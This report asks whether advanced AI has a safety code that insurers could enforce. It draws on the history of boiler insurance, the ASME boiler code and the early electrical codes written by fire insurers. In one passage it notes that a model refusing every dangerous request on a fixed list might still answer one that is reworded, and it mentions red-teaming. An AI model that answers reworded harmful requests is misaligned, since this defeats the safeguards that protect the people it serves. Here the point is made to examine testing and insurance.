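# Does advanced AI have a code of safe practice that insurers could enforce?

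## What does an insurer need from a safety code?

A safety code, such as a building or electrical code, is a published set of technical rules for building, testing and operating something safely, which a recognised body keeps up to date. Governments enforce many of these codes, but insurers have long enforced them too, by charging more to people who ignore the rules or refusing to cover them. Insurers are now beginning to sell cover for harm caused by artificial intelligence (AI), and some scholars and firms have suggested that insurers could police AI in the same way, which assumes that AI has a safety code to enforce.

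A steam boiler inspector could measure the thickness of a boiler plate with a gauge and look up in a table how much pressure the plate would hold. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, consists of billions of numbers set by training, and no table connects any of them with the chance of an accident. An inspector could ask the model questions and grade its answers, or ask the company for its safety policy. Whether either would serve an insurer as well as the gauge did depends on how insurers use such information.

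"Advanced AI" covers both the most capable general-purpose models and the products that companies build on them. The company that trains a model is its developer, and a company that uses the model in a product or in its own work is a deployer. A clinic's booking assistant can fail in ways that have little to do with the underlying model, so good evidence about one may not be evidence about the other.

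### Some insurance vocabulary

An insurer bases its price, the premium, on the expected loss, which is the chance of a loss during the policy multiplied by its likely size. If one warehouse in a hundred burns down each year, and a fire costs $1 million, the expected loss is $10,000 per warehouse per year. The insurer adds its running costs, a profit margin and an allowance for unusually bad years. Owners will pay more than their expected loss to avoid a small chance of ruin.

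The "one in a hundred" figure comes from records of past fires. Such records hardly exist for AI. Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, writes in Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) that insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents, and that past harms will often be a weak guide to the most important future ones because the technology changes so fast.

Insurers judge their results by the loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums earned. An insurer that earns $10 million in premiums and pays $6 million in claims has a loss ratio of 60 per cent, and has to meet its expenses from the remaining $4 million. An insurer can have a good loss ratio without being able to tell careful customers from careless ones, because the ratio only shows whether it charged its customers enough as a group.

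Insurers tell them apart through underwriting, in which they decide whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what terms. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, two American law professors, describe this process in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), of which the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, published a shorter version. Applicants fill in long questionnaires. For some kinds of cover the insurer verifies the answers, with a medical test for life insurance or a site survey for pollution insurance. Checking everybody is expensive, so insurers often trust the answers and scrutinise an application only if the customer later makes a claim. If they find a material falsehood on which they relied, they can cancel the policy and refuse to pay.

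An underwriter has two main ways to ask customers to take a precaution. A policy condition is something the customer must do for the cover to start or stay in force, such as keeping a sprinkler system in working order. A premium credit is a discount for a safety measure. Car insurers, according to Ben-Shahar and Logue, often took 20 per cent off for a LoJack, a transmitter that helps to recover a stolen car. The device also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, which benefits an insurer that covers many of those cars but not the owner who installs it.

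An insurer can exclude a kind of loss from cover without knowing how to make that loss less likely. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes insurers as poised to exclude some or all uses of AI from business policies because they find the risks too broad and obscure to price.

Insurers also face moral hazard, which is the weakening of the motive to take care once someone else bears the loss. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, whom Ben-Shahar and Logue quote, said that the fuller the cover, the less reason the customer has to prevent the insured event. Insurers usually respond with a deductible, the first part of any loss, which the customer pays. They can also use monitoring and policy conditions.

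### Design, performance and process rules

Codes contain several kinds of rule, and an insurer can use each differently. A design rule fixes a measurable feature of the thing itself, such as the maximum height of a step in a staircase, which anybody with a tape measure can check. A performance rule fixes a result that the maker must show in a test, but leaves the design open. For example, a medicine bottle counts as child-resistant if enough of a panel of small children fail to open it. A process rule governs what an organisation must do, document or decide. It might require a restaurant to write down where its food could spoil and to log fridge temperatures, but a restaurant can follow the rule fully and still serve spoiled food.

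*Performance-based regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) describes the basic choice between prescribing a firm's actions and writing the goal itself into the rule. The purest performance rule would be "be safe", but no inspector could check it. Process rules are also called "management-based regulation", the term used in *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003). Real codes mix all of these types, and many rules fall between them.

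Regulators generally say they prefer performance rules. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues) calls them the accepted best practice but notes that agencies often fall back on design rules. The usual argument for performance rules is that firms know their own business and will find cheaper or better ways to reach the goal, whereas a design rule tends to lock in the technology available when it was written. That is a serious drawback in a field that changes as fast as AI.

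But a performance rule depends on its test. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) warns that firms will meet the test in whatever way suits them best, which may do little for the purpose of the rule. A model that refuses every dangerous request on a fixed list might still answer one of them if it is reworded. A design rule such as a maximum step height is easy to check, but it is worthless if somebody guessed the number. Process rules are the hardest to connect with losses, but they are the easiest to write when nobody yet knows the right design or test, so a young field is likely to have many of them.

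### Do insurers make anything safer?

The idea that insurers reduce harm by setting, pricing and checking safety requirements is called regulation by insurance. Ben-Shahar and Logue think that it often works, and sometimes better than government. An insurer has claims records that courts and agencies lack, it loses money when it misjudges a risk, and once the customer has paid the premium, it gains from every accident that is avoided. Competition adds to the incentive, since an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it and undercut its rivals. An insurer can also charge owners more for going without sprinklers and let each one choose, whereas an agency has to decide whether everyone must fit them. Insurers also turn vague legal duties into plain rules. For example, they apply drivers' legal duty to take "due care" by presuming that whoever hit the car in front was at fault. As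 evidence, Ben-Shahar and Logue cite the institute that car insurers fund to crash-test vehicles, the insurance industry's part in writing fire codes, and workers' compensation, where pricing by injury record appears to have made larger employers safer. They do not think that insurers always do better than the state.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz answered a decade later in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Insurance weakens the motive to take care, and insurers use deductibles, conditions and inspections to restore some of that care. Abraham and Schwarcz's main objection is that this almost always leads to fewer accidents than careless insurance would, but no fewer than if there were no insurance at all. They think insurers face large obstacles to doing more. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reviews the failures that sceptics cite, such as some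 insurers charging too little to win market share and others coaching customers to avoid lawsuits rather than accidents. Abraham and Schwarcz do not count the deductible as a safety tool of insurance, since it is just the part of the loss that the customer has not insured. Trout accepts this but replies that small deductibles can have an outsized effect on behaviour.

Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, though he did the research before he joined. He accepts the sceptics' baseline, and the evidence he gathers against it is mixed. Studies of pollution insurance suggest that cover for small, frequent spills sometimes made firms more careless, while cover for disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have made them safer. So insurance can make firms safer, but whether it does depends heavily on the kind of risk.

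Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that, with no clear consensus on how to secure an AI system, insurers will set premiums by a firm's size and sector, and companies will learn that safety work earns them nothing. Trout (2026) responds in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that even crude premiums rise with the scale of a company's activity, and so restrain the industry as a whole. That may well be right, but a premium that ignores precautions cannot reward any particular one. An insurer can make money from AI without a code, but it needs one if it wants to change how its customers build and run their systems.

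### Four tests for an enforceable practice

The four tests below set out how good a practice must be before an insurer can sensibly enforce it. They are this report's own, and no insurer or standards body has adopted them.

1. People understand how the thing fails.
2. The rule states what it requires in measurable terms.
3. An outsider can check whether the customer complies.
4. Evidence links compliance to fewer or smaller losses, and the link holds for the length of the policy.

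A practice can pass some of these and fail others. A practice is validated if there is evidence that it leads to fewer or smaller losses, as there is for smoke detectors.

Understanding the failure matters most where claims are rare. An insurer with decades of house fire claims could discover that smoke detectors help without any theory of fire. With few claims, it has to reason from causes, as insurers do when they use physics-based models of hurricane damage. This can work well. Trout reports that nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated about one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which was roughly right, while a government report of the time had estimated one in 20,000. Reasoning from causes works badly when nobody has thought of the failure. Insurers had not priced in the attacks of September 11 or the long lockdowns of the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Trout,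 AI companies are still mapping the weak points of their own technology, which puts AI somewhere between the well-understood failures and the unforeseen ones.

Measurable terms are an easier requirement to meet. An inspector can check whether a model refuses 99 of 100 specified requests, whether or not 99 is the right figure, but can't check whether it was tested "thoroughly". AI has an advantage here because experts can deliberately attack a live system to see what breaks, which nobody can do to a working reactor. Trout points out that this practice, called red-teaming, is cheap.

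Whether an outsider can check compliance depends partly on access. A car insurer can fit a device that records how a customer brakes. Software is harder to check, and a questionnaire can mislead even when every answer is honest. Schwarcz and Wolff describe a company that requires a second proof of identity at login but has forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. They expect AI systems to be even harder to assess. A deployer that rents its model from a developer may be unable to see how the developer trained or tested it, and the deployer's insurer will see even less.

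The demand for evidence is the one that will be hard for most practices to meet, because careful people adopt precautions more readily than careless ones. Trout cites a study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in the hope of a discount. Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, and volunteers became 30 per cent safer once monitored. Only the second finding is an effect of the monitoring, but a simple comparison of monitored and unmonitored drivers would have mixed the two. An insurer might be content to give a discount for a mere sign of a careful customer, but careless customers can then copy the sign to get the discount.

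Fewer claims can also be misleading, because a company can lower its liability without preventing harm, for instance by destroying records of its own negligence. An insurer might count that as a success, but it would not help insurance make AI safer.

Safety evidence also goes out of date. A sound boiler plate loses strength slowly, and an inspector can measure it again. Evidence about an AI product can go out of date faster, because attackers change their methods once a defence becomes common, and a developer can replace the model behind the product halfway through a one-year policy. A test of the old model is then weak evidence about the new one, even if the product's name and the insurance contract stay the same.

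## How did boiler insurers come to have design rules to enforce?

The first American boiler insurer opened in 1866, almost half a century before the first national boiler code came out in 1915. In the meantime, insurers relied on their inspectors' judgement and, later, on their own standards. Engineers in Philadelphia had learned a good deal about why boilers burst thirty years before the first insurer opened, which gave insurers an advantage from the start.

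### Why boilers burst

Steamboat crews of the 1820s knew that boilers tended to explode when the water ran low, but they did not know why. One popular theory was that the water split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded. Another was that water added to an overheated boiler flashed into steam at enormous pressure.

The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for promoting the mechanical arts, took an interest in the problem soon after its founding in 1824. By 1827 it was offering a medal for inventions in the field, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. It got the chance to do large experiments in 1830, when the steamboat Helen McGregor exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. Congress asked the Treasury to investigate, and the Treasury paid the Institute to do the work. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific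 research.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes how a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, ran careful experiments between 1831 and 1836 and blew up test boilers in a quarry outside Philadelphia. The team found that the water did not split into gases, that fresh water lowered the pressure in an overheated boiler instead of raising it, and that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure. Low water was dangerous because it left metal exposed to the fire, which weakened the metal.

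These results explained the once mysterious explosions: a boiler burst when its shell was too weak for the pressure inside. Engineers could measure both the shell's strength and the pressure. In 1837 the Institute published a separate report, which Routledge lists among its boiler papers, on the strength of boiler materials.

The findings spread slowly. The Institute printed only 500 copies outside its own journal, and few people on the rivers read them. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of long extracts.

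Congress passed a safety law in 1838 that required steamboat owners to have their boilers inspected twice a year, but it gave the inspectors no criteria. Inspectors' only income from the job was the $5 the owner paid for each inspection, so many inspections were perfunctory and some were fraudulent. A second law in 1852 put inspectors on the government's payroll and told them what to check. Working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch, and every year inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and pump it up to one and a half times its working pressure. Each boat needed safety valves, one of them in a locked case to prevent tampering, and boiler makers had to use iron plate stamped with its quality.

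### Selling insurance without a code

Boiler insurance began in England. After a disastrous explosion in 1854, steam users in Manchester formed an association to inspect boilers, but it did not pay for losses. In 1859 another English company became the first to insure boilers as well as inspect them.

American boiler insurance came out of the Polytechnic Club, a group of young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, who began meeting in 1857 to discuss science. American boilers were exploding about once every four days in the 1850s, according to HSB, the company the club's members went on to found. They reasoned that inspections would make boilers safer, and that insurance would give owners a reason to have inspections and guarantee that they were done well. They founded the company, then called the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, on June 30, 1866, a year after an explosion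 on the steamboat Sultana killed at least 1,500 people.

The founders had very little data to base prices on. They looked at the meagre records of the English companies but probably relied mostly on their own judgement, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for the fiftieth anniversary of boiler insurance in America. They charged 1 to 1.5 per cent of the sum insured each year, with higher rates for higher pressures. A plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover would have paid $40 a year at 80 psi.

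By April 1869 the boiler insurer Hartford had 2,500 boilers in its care, and it said in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* that it had taken on no risk until the boilers were in good repair. This was a policy condition, although no published code yet defined "good repair". In January 1871 its inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and tested 106 of them with water pressure. They found 431 defects and considered 163 of them dangerous, according to a company report reproduced in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023).

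All this inspection was expensive. Fitch puts it at about half of all premium income, whereas many insurers today save money by trusting a questionnaire. He also gives a formula for the basic premium:

premium = 2M + N(0.10M + 25) + L

M is the amount of insurance in thousands of dollars, N is the number of boilers, and L adjusts for the cost of sending inspectors to that district. For three boilers and $50,000 of cover, the formula gives $190 plus L. Of the $190, $115 is for losses and $75 is for inspection and overheads.

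The formula does not lower the price for a thicker plate or a better valve. Fitch knew that some kinds of boiler and some trades had worse records, but pressure had stopped being an important factor in the price in the early 1880s. Insurers seem to have enforced safety mainly by inspecting boilers and refusing to insure bad ones, and much less by giving discounts for good ones.

Hartford eventually wrote its own rules for designing, making and maintaining boilers, which became known as the Hartford Standards. According to the company's own history, they "quickly" became the specifications for the trade. The timeline in Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* dates them to 1888, when the company had been selling insurance for 22 years.

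According to Brennan, the American Boiler Manufacturers' Association adopted the Hartford Standards in 1889 as its Uniform Steam Boiler Specifications. But Edward Meier, a boiler maker who worked on the association's specifications, writes in *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service* (1903) that the association began in 1889 with standards for materials and did not adopt uniform specifications for boilers until October 4, 1898. The two accounts may refer to different documents. By either account, the makers agreed on common rules well before there was a national code.

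### From company rules to a national code

An association's rules bound only people who chose to follow them, so the boiler makers lobbied for state inspection laws in 1890, 1891, 1892, 1895 and 1896. They failed every time. Legislators thought any such law would be a hardship for people who made or bought the portable boilers used on farms and at oil wells. These boilers needed the most attention. Meier counted 1,985 reported explosions in country districts between 1886 and 1896 and only 157 in cities and towns, although the cities and towns had far more steam power.

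Opinion changed after March 10, 1905, when a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people, injuring 117 and levelling the building. A five-person Board of Boiler Rules then drafted a short set of rules, which the Massachusetts legislature endorsed. Other states passed their own boiler laws, which created a new problem for manufacturers who sold across state lines. Brennan quotes a campaigner for uniform laws who had seen one boiler with 22 stamps on it, one for each state standard.

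The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) began writing one code for everybody in 1911. ASME records that Meier, by then its president, proposed the project, and the society appointed a committee that September. The committee included two professors, a steel producer, boiler makers and an insurance engineer. The code is dated 1914, but the committee submitted its final report in February 1915. ASME describes the first edition as a single book of 114 small pages.

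ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* records that some engineers and company officials called the code too complicated or too regulatory, and that some boiler makers objected to limits on steam pressure. Several railway managers wanted inspection requirements different from those for stationary boilers. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer involved in boiler manufacturing, wrote to ASME in 1914 to protest against "propaganda" for state control of boiler design. He accused the society of trying to sabotage his company and others.

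The committee replied in the letter that accompanied its report. The California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916) reprinted the letter with the full code. The committee wrote that the main purpose was safe boilers, but that it had avoided "undue hardship" by not departing too widely from existing practice. It asked ASME to set up a permanent committee that would revise the rules as the technology advanced and hold a meeting at least every two years where all interested parties could speak. It also said that its advisers had approved the rules unanimously. Four of the advisers came from ASME's railway sub-committee, and several others represented boiler manufacturers.

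This was a reasonable answer to the charge that outsiders were imposing rules on the trade. Steel and boiler makers had met the committee in September 1914 and suggested changes to the specification for steel plate. But the code depended heavily on what good manufacturers were already doing. The committee could avoid wide departures from existing practice because decades of experience and several earlier sets of rules had made much of that practice sound.

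The code had no legal force until governments adopted it, and ASME notes that no system existed in 1914 for applying it uniformly. Hartford's representatives sat on both sub-committees that wrote California's draft orders. Under those orders, a boiler that an insurer inspected would be exempt from the state's annual inspection if the insurer followed the state's rules and its inspectors passed a state examination. The insurer would also have to tell the state whenever it refused or cancelled cover on a boiler, and why.

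State officials formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors in 1919 to enforce the code consistently. Forty-nine states have now made parts of the code law.

### What an inspector could calculate

The code's rule for the shell of a boiler is a short formula:

safe pressure = (tensile strength × plate thickness × joint efficiency) ÷ (inside radius × safety factor)

Tensile strength is the pull that breaks the steel, in pounds per square inch of its cross-section. Joint efficiency allows for the rivet holes, which make a seam weaker than solid plate. An efficiency of 0.80 means the seam has 80 per cent of the plate's strength. To find the efficiency, an engineer calculates the joint's strength against each way it could fail and uses the lowest result.

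Take a boiler with an inside radius of 30 inches, made from half-inch plate with a tensile strength of 55,000 psi and a joint efficiency of 0.80. Without the safety factor, the formula gives the pressure at which the shell should burst:

55,000 × 0.5 × 0.80 ÷ 30 = 733 psi

The code set the safety factor at 5 for new boilers, so a boiler with a calculated bursting pressure of about 735 psi could run at no more than about 147 psi.

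The formula comes from simple mechanics. In a slice of the boiler one inch long, the steam pushes the two halves apart with a force equal to the pressure multiplied by the diameter, and the plate on each side holds them together. Doubling the diameter doubles the force, so the plate has to be twice as thick to hold the same pressure.

Now suppose corrosion thins the plate to 0.375 inches. The bursting pressure falls to 550 psi and the safe pressure to 110 psi. If the owner keeps running the boiler at 147 psi, it probably won't burst that day, but the safety factor has dropped from 5 to 3.75. An inspector who measures the plate can tell the owner exactly how far to lower the pressure.

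Much of the work behind the code went into making sure every number in the formula could be trusted. A federal law of 1872 required plate makers to stamp the tensile strength on plates for steamboat boilers, and a false stamp carried up to two years in prison. In 1877 the steamboat inspectors began checking the stamps with testing machines. The ASME code required the manufacturer to stretch one sample from every plate until it broke and bend two more. A finished plate could be at most 0.01 inches thinner than specified, a difference that would lower the safe pressure in this example by only 3 psi.

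The safety factor allowed for what remained unknown. California proposed a factor of at least 5.5 for a boiler of unknown age with overlapping seams, and at least 6 for a newly installed boiler without the ASME stamp. The half-inch boiler above would then be limited to 122 psi instead of 147. The owner had to run the boiler at a lower pressure because of the uncertainty, and the insurer did not need to work out a surcharge. Iowa Legislature (2025) still uses the same plate formula for older boilers.

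Even a strong plate can burst if the pressure keeps rising, so the code also required safety valves, which are spring-loaded and open by themselves at a set pressure. A boiler needed enough of them to release all the steam it could make without the pressure rising more than 6 per cent above the limit. For the boiler in the example, that is about 155 psi. An inspector could check this by shutting every other outlet and making the fire as hot as possible.

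A safety valve does not protect a boiler whose plate has corroded thin. A valve set to open at 147 psi stays shut at 140 psi, even if corrosion has reduced the boiler's safe limit to 110. Owners could also interfere with the valves. Hartford's journal, which Fitch reproduces, listed 1,489 overloaded safety valves for 1915, of which inspectors considered 453 dangerous.

The water-pressure test finds weak spots that a calculation might miss, such as a badly made joint. Water barely compresses, so a boiler that breaks during the test releases little energy. By contrast, *Steam*, a handbook from the boiler maker Babcock & Wilcox, quotes an estimate that a plain cylindrical boiler with steam at 100 psi stores enough energy to throw itself more than three and a half miles into the air.

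But the test is quite crude. At one and a half times the working pressure, the example boiler would have to hold 220 psi. By the formula, its plate could wear down to 0.15 inches before bursting at that pressure, although it would probably stretch or leak first. So a boiler could pass the water test while far below the required strength, and an inspector also needed to measure the plate.

The table applies the four tests for an enforceable practice to these rules.

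| | Plate thickness | Safety valve | Water-pressure test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people understand the failure? | Yes: the shell is too weak for the pressure | Yes: the boiler makes steam faster than it can escape | Partly: the test finds a weakness but may not explain it |
| Is the requirement measurable? | Yes, in inches and psi | Yes: no more than 6 per cent over the limit | Yes: the boiler must hold 1.5 times its working pressure |
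| Can an outsider check it? | Yes, when the boiler is cold and open | Yes, with the fire at its hottest | Yes, by watching the gauge |
| Does evidence link it to fewer losses? | Mainly mechanics and tests of materials | Mainly mechanics | Steamboat records after 1852, but other rules began at the same time |

The plate rule is a design rule, and the other two are mostly performance rules. All three do well on the first three tests. There is less evidence on losses than one might expect. Fitch, for example, does not compare claims for boilers that met a plate rule with claims for boilers that did not. Insurers could manage without such a comparison because they could work out from mechanics whether each change would raise or lower the risk, and roughly by how much. Corrosion was also usually slow enough for a yearly inspection to catch it before the policy ran out.

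They did not understand every failure. American Machinist described a fairly new, well-made and well-maintained boiler that blew to pieces at its usual pressure of 90 psi. The explosion killed the fireman and Patrick Shields, a Hartford inspector who had been in the boiler room for no more than five minutes.

### Did insurers make boilers safer?

Thirty years after Hartford opened, boilers across the country were exploding at least as often as in 1880, and about twice as often as in the 1850s. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* cites Hartford's records for 1880, which list 170 explosions, 259 deaths and 555 injuries, though ASME gives 159 explosions for that year. *Steam* reports 198 explosions for 1887 and a ten-year average close to the 1880 and 1887 counts. Meier's figures for 1886 to 1896 average about 195 explosions a year.

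However, the number of boilers was growing quickly. ASME estimates that the country had about 100,000 by 1890, which would mean very roughly one in 500 exploded each year. Typical pressures had also risen, from 30 psi in 1850 to 80 psi in 1890. The risk from each boiler may well have fallen, but these counts can't show it. They also don't extend past the publication of the code. ASME calls the later safety record of equipment built to its code "outstanding" but gives no figures.

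Better numbers exist for steamboats on the western rivers, because Langlois and colleagues could compare explosions with the distance people travelled.

| Year | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 0.080 | 0.60 |
| 1838 | 0.024 | 0.47 |
| 1852 | 0.008 | 0.12 |
| 1860 | 0.002 | 0.04 |

Explosions varied a good deal from year to year, but they had fallen by about 90 per cent before the law of 1852 took effect. Langlois and colleagues credit better machinery and better management. One important invention was a separate pump that kept feeding water to the boilers while the boat was at a dock, where most explosions happened.

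They then used statistics to separate the effect of the laws from this existing trend. The 1838 law, which required inspections but set no criteria for them, had no detectable effect, but the 1852 law reduced explosions. They calculate that there would have been 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles in 1853 if the old trend had continued, but the actual figure was 0.0022. Over the eight years to 1860, the explosion rate was a little over a third of the predicted rate. They think the water-pressure tests were especially important.

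The paper is a draft with only eight years of data after the law, and new pumps, better water gauges and stronger boiler ends were all spreading at about the same time. It does test whether the drop might have started earlier, using 1848 or 1850 as the law's date, and finds no significant effect for either year. The contrast between the two laws is still striking, although the second changed how inspectors were paid as well as what they checked. Hartford did not yet exist, so American boiler insurers played no part in the drop.

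Steamboats kept getting safer after that. Meier reports one accidental death for about every 139,000 passengers around 1860, and one for every 2.3 million in the decade to 1888. He credits government inspection, and the testing of plates from 1877 probably helped. But his figures cover every kind of accident, and he was campaigning for a better inspection law when he published them.

The case for insurers rests mostly on what their inspectors found. Between 1906 and 1915 they reported almost 1.7 million defects, of which about 184,000 were dangerous. Repairing these very likely prevented some explosions, but nobody knows how many, since many defective boilers would have survived another year. Fitch also claims that scientific inspection lowers the loss ratio, but he gives no figures. A company that refuses boilers in poor repair would have fewer claims than average even if its later inspections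 achieved nothing.

Premium rates fell too, from between 1 and 1.5 per cent of the sum insured in the early years to an average of less than 1 per cent by 1913. Fewer explosions would explain the fall, but so would competition, since Hartford had no competitors in the American market for its first 17 years and 13 companies were in the business by 1916. Boilers were also changing. Brennan lists steel plate in place of wrought iron, drums with stronger seams and new water-tube designs among the advances of 1860 to 1899. Insurers may have sped up some of these advances, but they did not invent them, and uninsured owners benefited too.

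No available figures separate the effects of these causes. Based on the evidence, I think insurers contributed to the improvement, mostly by finding worn-out boilers and helping to write the rules.

Most locomotive boilers were uninsured. Fitch describes locomotives' record as extremely bad, with explosions that wrecked whole engines. A few years before he wrote, the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, had begun requiring companies to get its approval for how they designed, built and inspected these boilers. Fitch saw noticeably fewer explosions in the statistics for the latest year or two, and thought the new rules seemed to be working. If he was right, federal rules and inspections made locomotives safer with hardly any help from insurers.

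## How did fire insurers write rules for electricity while it was new?

New York's fire insurers adopted rules for electric lighting in October 1881. *Some History of Residential Wiring Practices in the U.S.* (Dini, 2006) dates Thomas Edison's exhibition of his new lamps at Menlo Park, New Jersey, to December 31, 1879, so the insurers had less than two years' experience to draw on. They had a national code by 1897, a much shorter wait than the boiler insurers had. Trout warns that AI insurers may struggle to find lasting safety measures because the technology changes fast. Electricity was changing fast too, so its code is a useful test of that worry.

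### Five rules in 1881

In May 1881 Edison wrote to the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of fire insurers, that his company's lighting was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". New England had at least 23 electrical fires by the end of that year, according to O'Reilly's *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*.

The insurers wrote their own rules rather than take Edison's word. Their standard of October 19, which survives as the New York Board of Fire Underwriters' *Text of 1881 "Code"*, had five rules and fits on one page. Wires needed 50 per cent more conductivity than the planned lamps required, and two coats of insulation. Installers had to keep the wires for ordinary bulbs at least 2.5 inches apart, and those for arc lamps at least 8 inches. Each arc lamp, which makes light with a continuous spark between two carbon rods, needed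 a glass globe with a closed bottom to catch hot fragments. Each building that took electricity from outside needed a shut-off where the supply came in.

Anybody could check the distances with a ruler, but the insulation only had to be "thorough" and of "some approved material", which left the inspector to decide what qualified. For the wire, the insurers relied on the applicant to send a three-foot sample and a certificate from "some known electrician" stating how much current it could carry. None of the rules mentioned a fuse.

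### How a current heats a wire

A wire resists the current that flows through it, and the resistance turns some of the electrical energy into heat:

heat = current² × resistance

Electricians measure current in amperes, resistance in ohms and heat per second in watts. Copper wire of the size called No. 12, about a twelfth of an inch thick, has a resistance of roughly 0.00159 ohm per foot. At 20 amperes, each foot gives off

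20 × 20 × 0.00159 = 0.64 watt

At 40 amperes it gives off 2.5 watts. The current has doubled and the heat has quadrupled.

The wire warms up until it loses heat to its surroundings as fast as the current supplies it. In the same surroundings, four times the heat raises the wire's temperature roughly four times as far above that of the air around it. A thicker wire has less resistance and stays cooler, and a wire in open air stays cooler than one inside a wooden moulding.

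The 50 per cent rule of 1881 did some good, because a wire that conducts 50 per cent better has a third less resistance and so gives off a third less heat at the same current. But if the owner later doubled the number of lamps, the current would double, and the wire would give off about 2.7 times as much heat as a wire without the extra conductivity would at the original load. The insurers had approved the original plan, but their rules did not stop the owner from exceeding it.

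A fuse is a short piece of metal in a circuit that melts and breaks the connection if the current gets too high. The 1897 edition of the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* limited rubber-covered No. 12 wire to 17 amperes and prohibited fuses rated above the wire's limit. An inspector could look up the wire's limit in a table and compare it with the fuse's rating.

Where a thick wire fed a thinner one, the thinner wire needed its own fuse unless the thick wire's fuse was small enough to protect both. No. 14 wire, for example, had a limit of 12 amperes. A 17-ampere fuse further up the circuit would let the wire carry enough current to give off twice as much heat as it did at 12 amperes.

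Fuses don't prevent every electrical fire, because a loose joint can get very hot at a current that the wire and fuse carry easily. The code therefore required installers to make each joint secure without solder and then solder it.

### Rival codes and the merger of 1897

After 1881 other insurers and trade bodies wrote their own rules. In 1890 the National Electric Light Association, which represented power companies, tried to unify these rules. It met manufacturers and 14 insurance organisations, which together represented at least 100 companies. They set up a joint bureau, and its subcommittee compiled a national code that insurers' associations around the country generally accepted. But the bureau's president never called another meeting, and the insurers went on changing the rules without the electrical companies.

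By March 1896, New York City alone had five bureaus that judged electrical work, and the results were confusing. That month the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules met in the hall of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which later wrote the boiler code. The conference's organisers had printed five sets of American and British rules side by side so delegates could compare them.

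One disagreement was about the most basic number in the rules, the current a wire could carry. For No. 0000 wire, a thick copper cable, two of the American codes allowed 175 amperes and the third allowed 218. A. E. Kennelly, a consulting engineer who had measured how much wires heat up in wooden mouldings, explained that the lower figure followed an 1888 London rule, which in effect let a wire get 10°C hotter than its surroundings at full load, while the higher figure allowed a rise of about 14°C. The British Board of Trade had recently settled on about 17°C.

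Kennelly suggested a simple test: a wire was safe if a person could keep a hand closed around it. Most people can do this up to about 50°C. On a 30°C summer day, the wire could therefore warm by 20°C, twice the rise the London rule allowed. Because heat grows with the square of the current, doubling the permitted rise allows only about 41 per cent more current. Kennelly thought the wire should normally run below that limit, since an accidental overload would otherwise push it past.

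S. D. Greene of General Electric thought 30°C would be safe. He also wanted the code to state the temperature its table was based on, because a layman who saw two such different figures without an explanation would be confused. Francis Jones of the Postal Telegraph Company worried about the cost of copper and insulation. He said the Board of Trade's conservative rules had stopped the whole business in London from growing, and reminded the insurers that they would earn no premiums from buildings nobody wired.

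The conference assigned a committee of seven to draft the code. Three members came from insurance, and the others represented electrical engineers, architects, street railways and power companies. Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting* reports that 1,200 people in the United States and Europe received the draft for comment. In 1897 the delegates voted unanimously to recommend the finished code to the nine national associations they represented.

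The committee settled the dispute over current by setting two limits, depending on the wire's covering.

| Rules for No. 0000 wire | Limit in amperes | Heat at the limit, compared with the strictest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Power companies and factory insurers, 1896 | 175 | 1.0 |
| National Board of Fire Underwriters, 1896 | 218 | 1.6 |
| National code, rubber-covered, 1897 | 210 | 1.4 |
| National code, weatherproof, 1897 | 312 | 3.2 |

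According to a note under the 1897 table, rubber-covered wire had the lower limit because heat gradually spoils rubber, not because the committee feared the rubber would catch fire. In effect, the code protected the insulation for as long as the wire was in the wall, which is much longer than the term of an insurance policy.

### Rules that did not work

C. H. Wilmerding, president of the National Electric Light Association, told delegates, "We cannot make a rule today that will last for twenty years." He was also tired of changes, because power companies often had to throw out stock that inspectors no longer accepted. He wanted a standing committee that could alter the rules in an orderly way.

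The National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules heard about several rules that had already caused problems. William Brophy of Boston's wire department thought he was responsible for the rule requiring a cut-off switch where the supply entered a building. He admitted that it did not always work well. Inspectors took the wording literally and had switches put in cellars, where firemen could not reach them, and Boston had to order some of them removed. The 1897 code called for the switch to be dry and "readily accessible" as well as close to the entrance.

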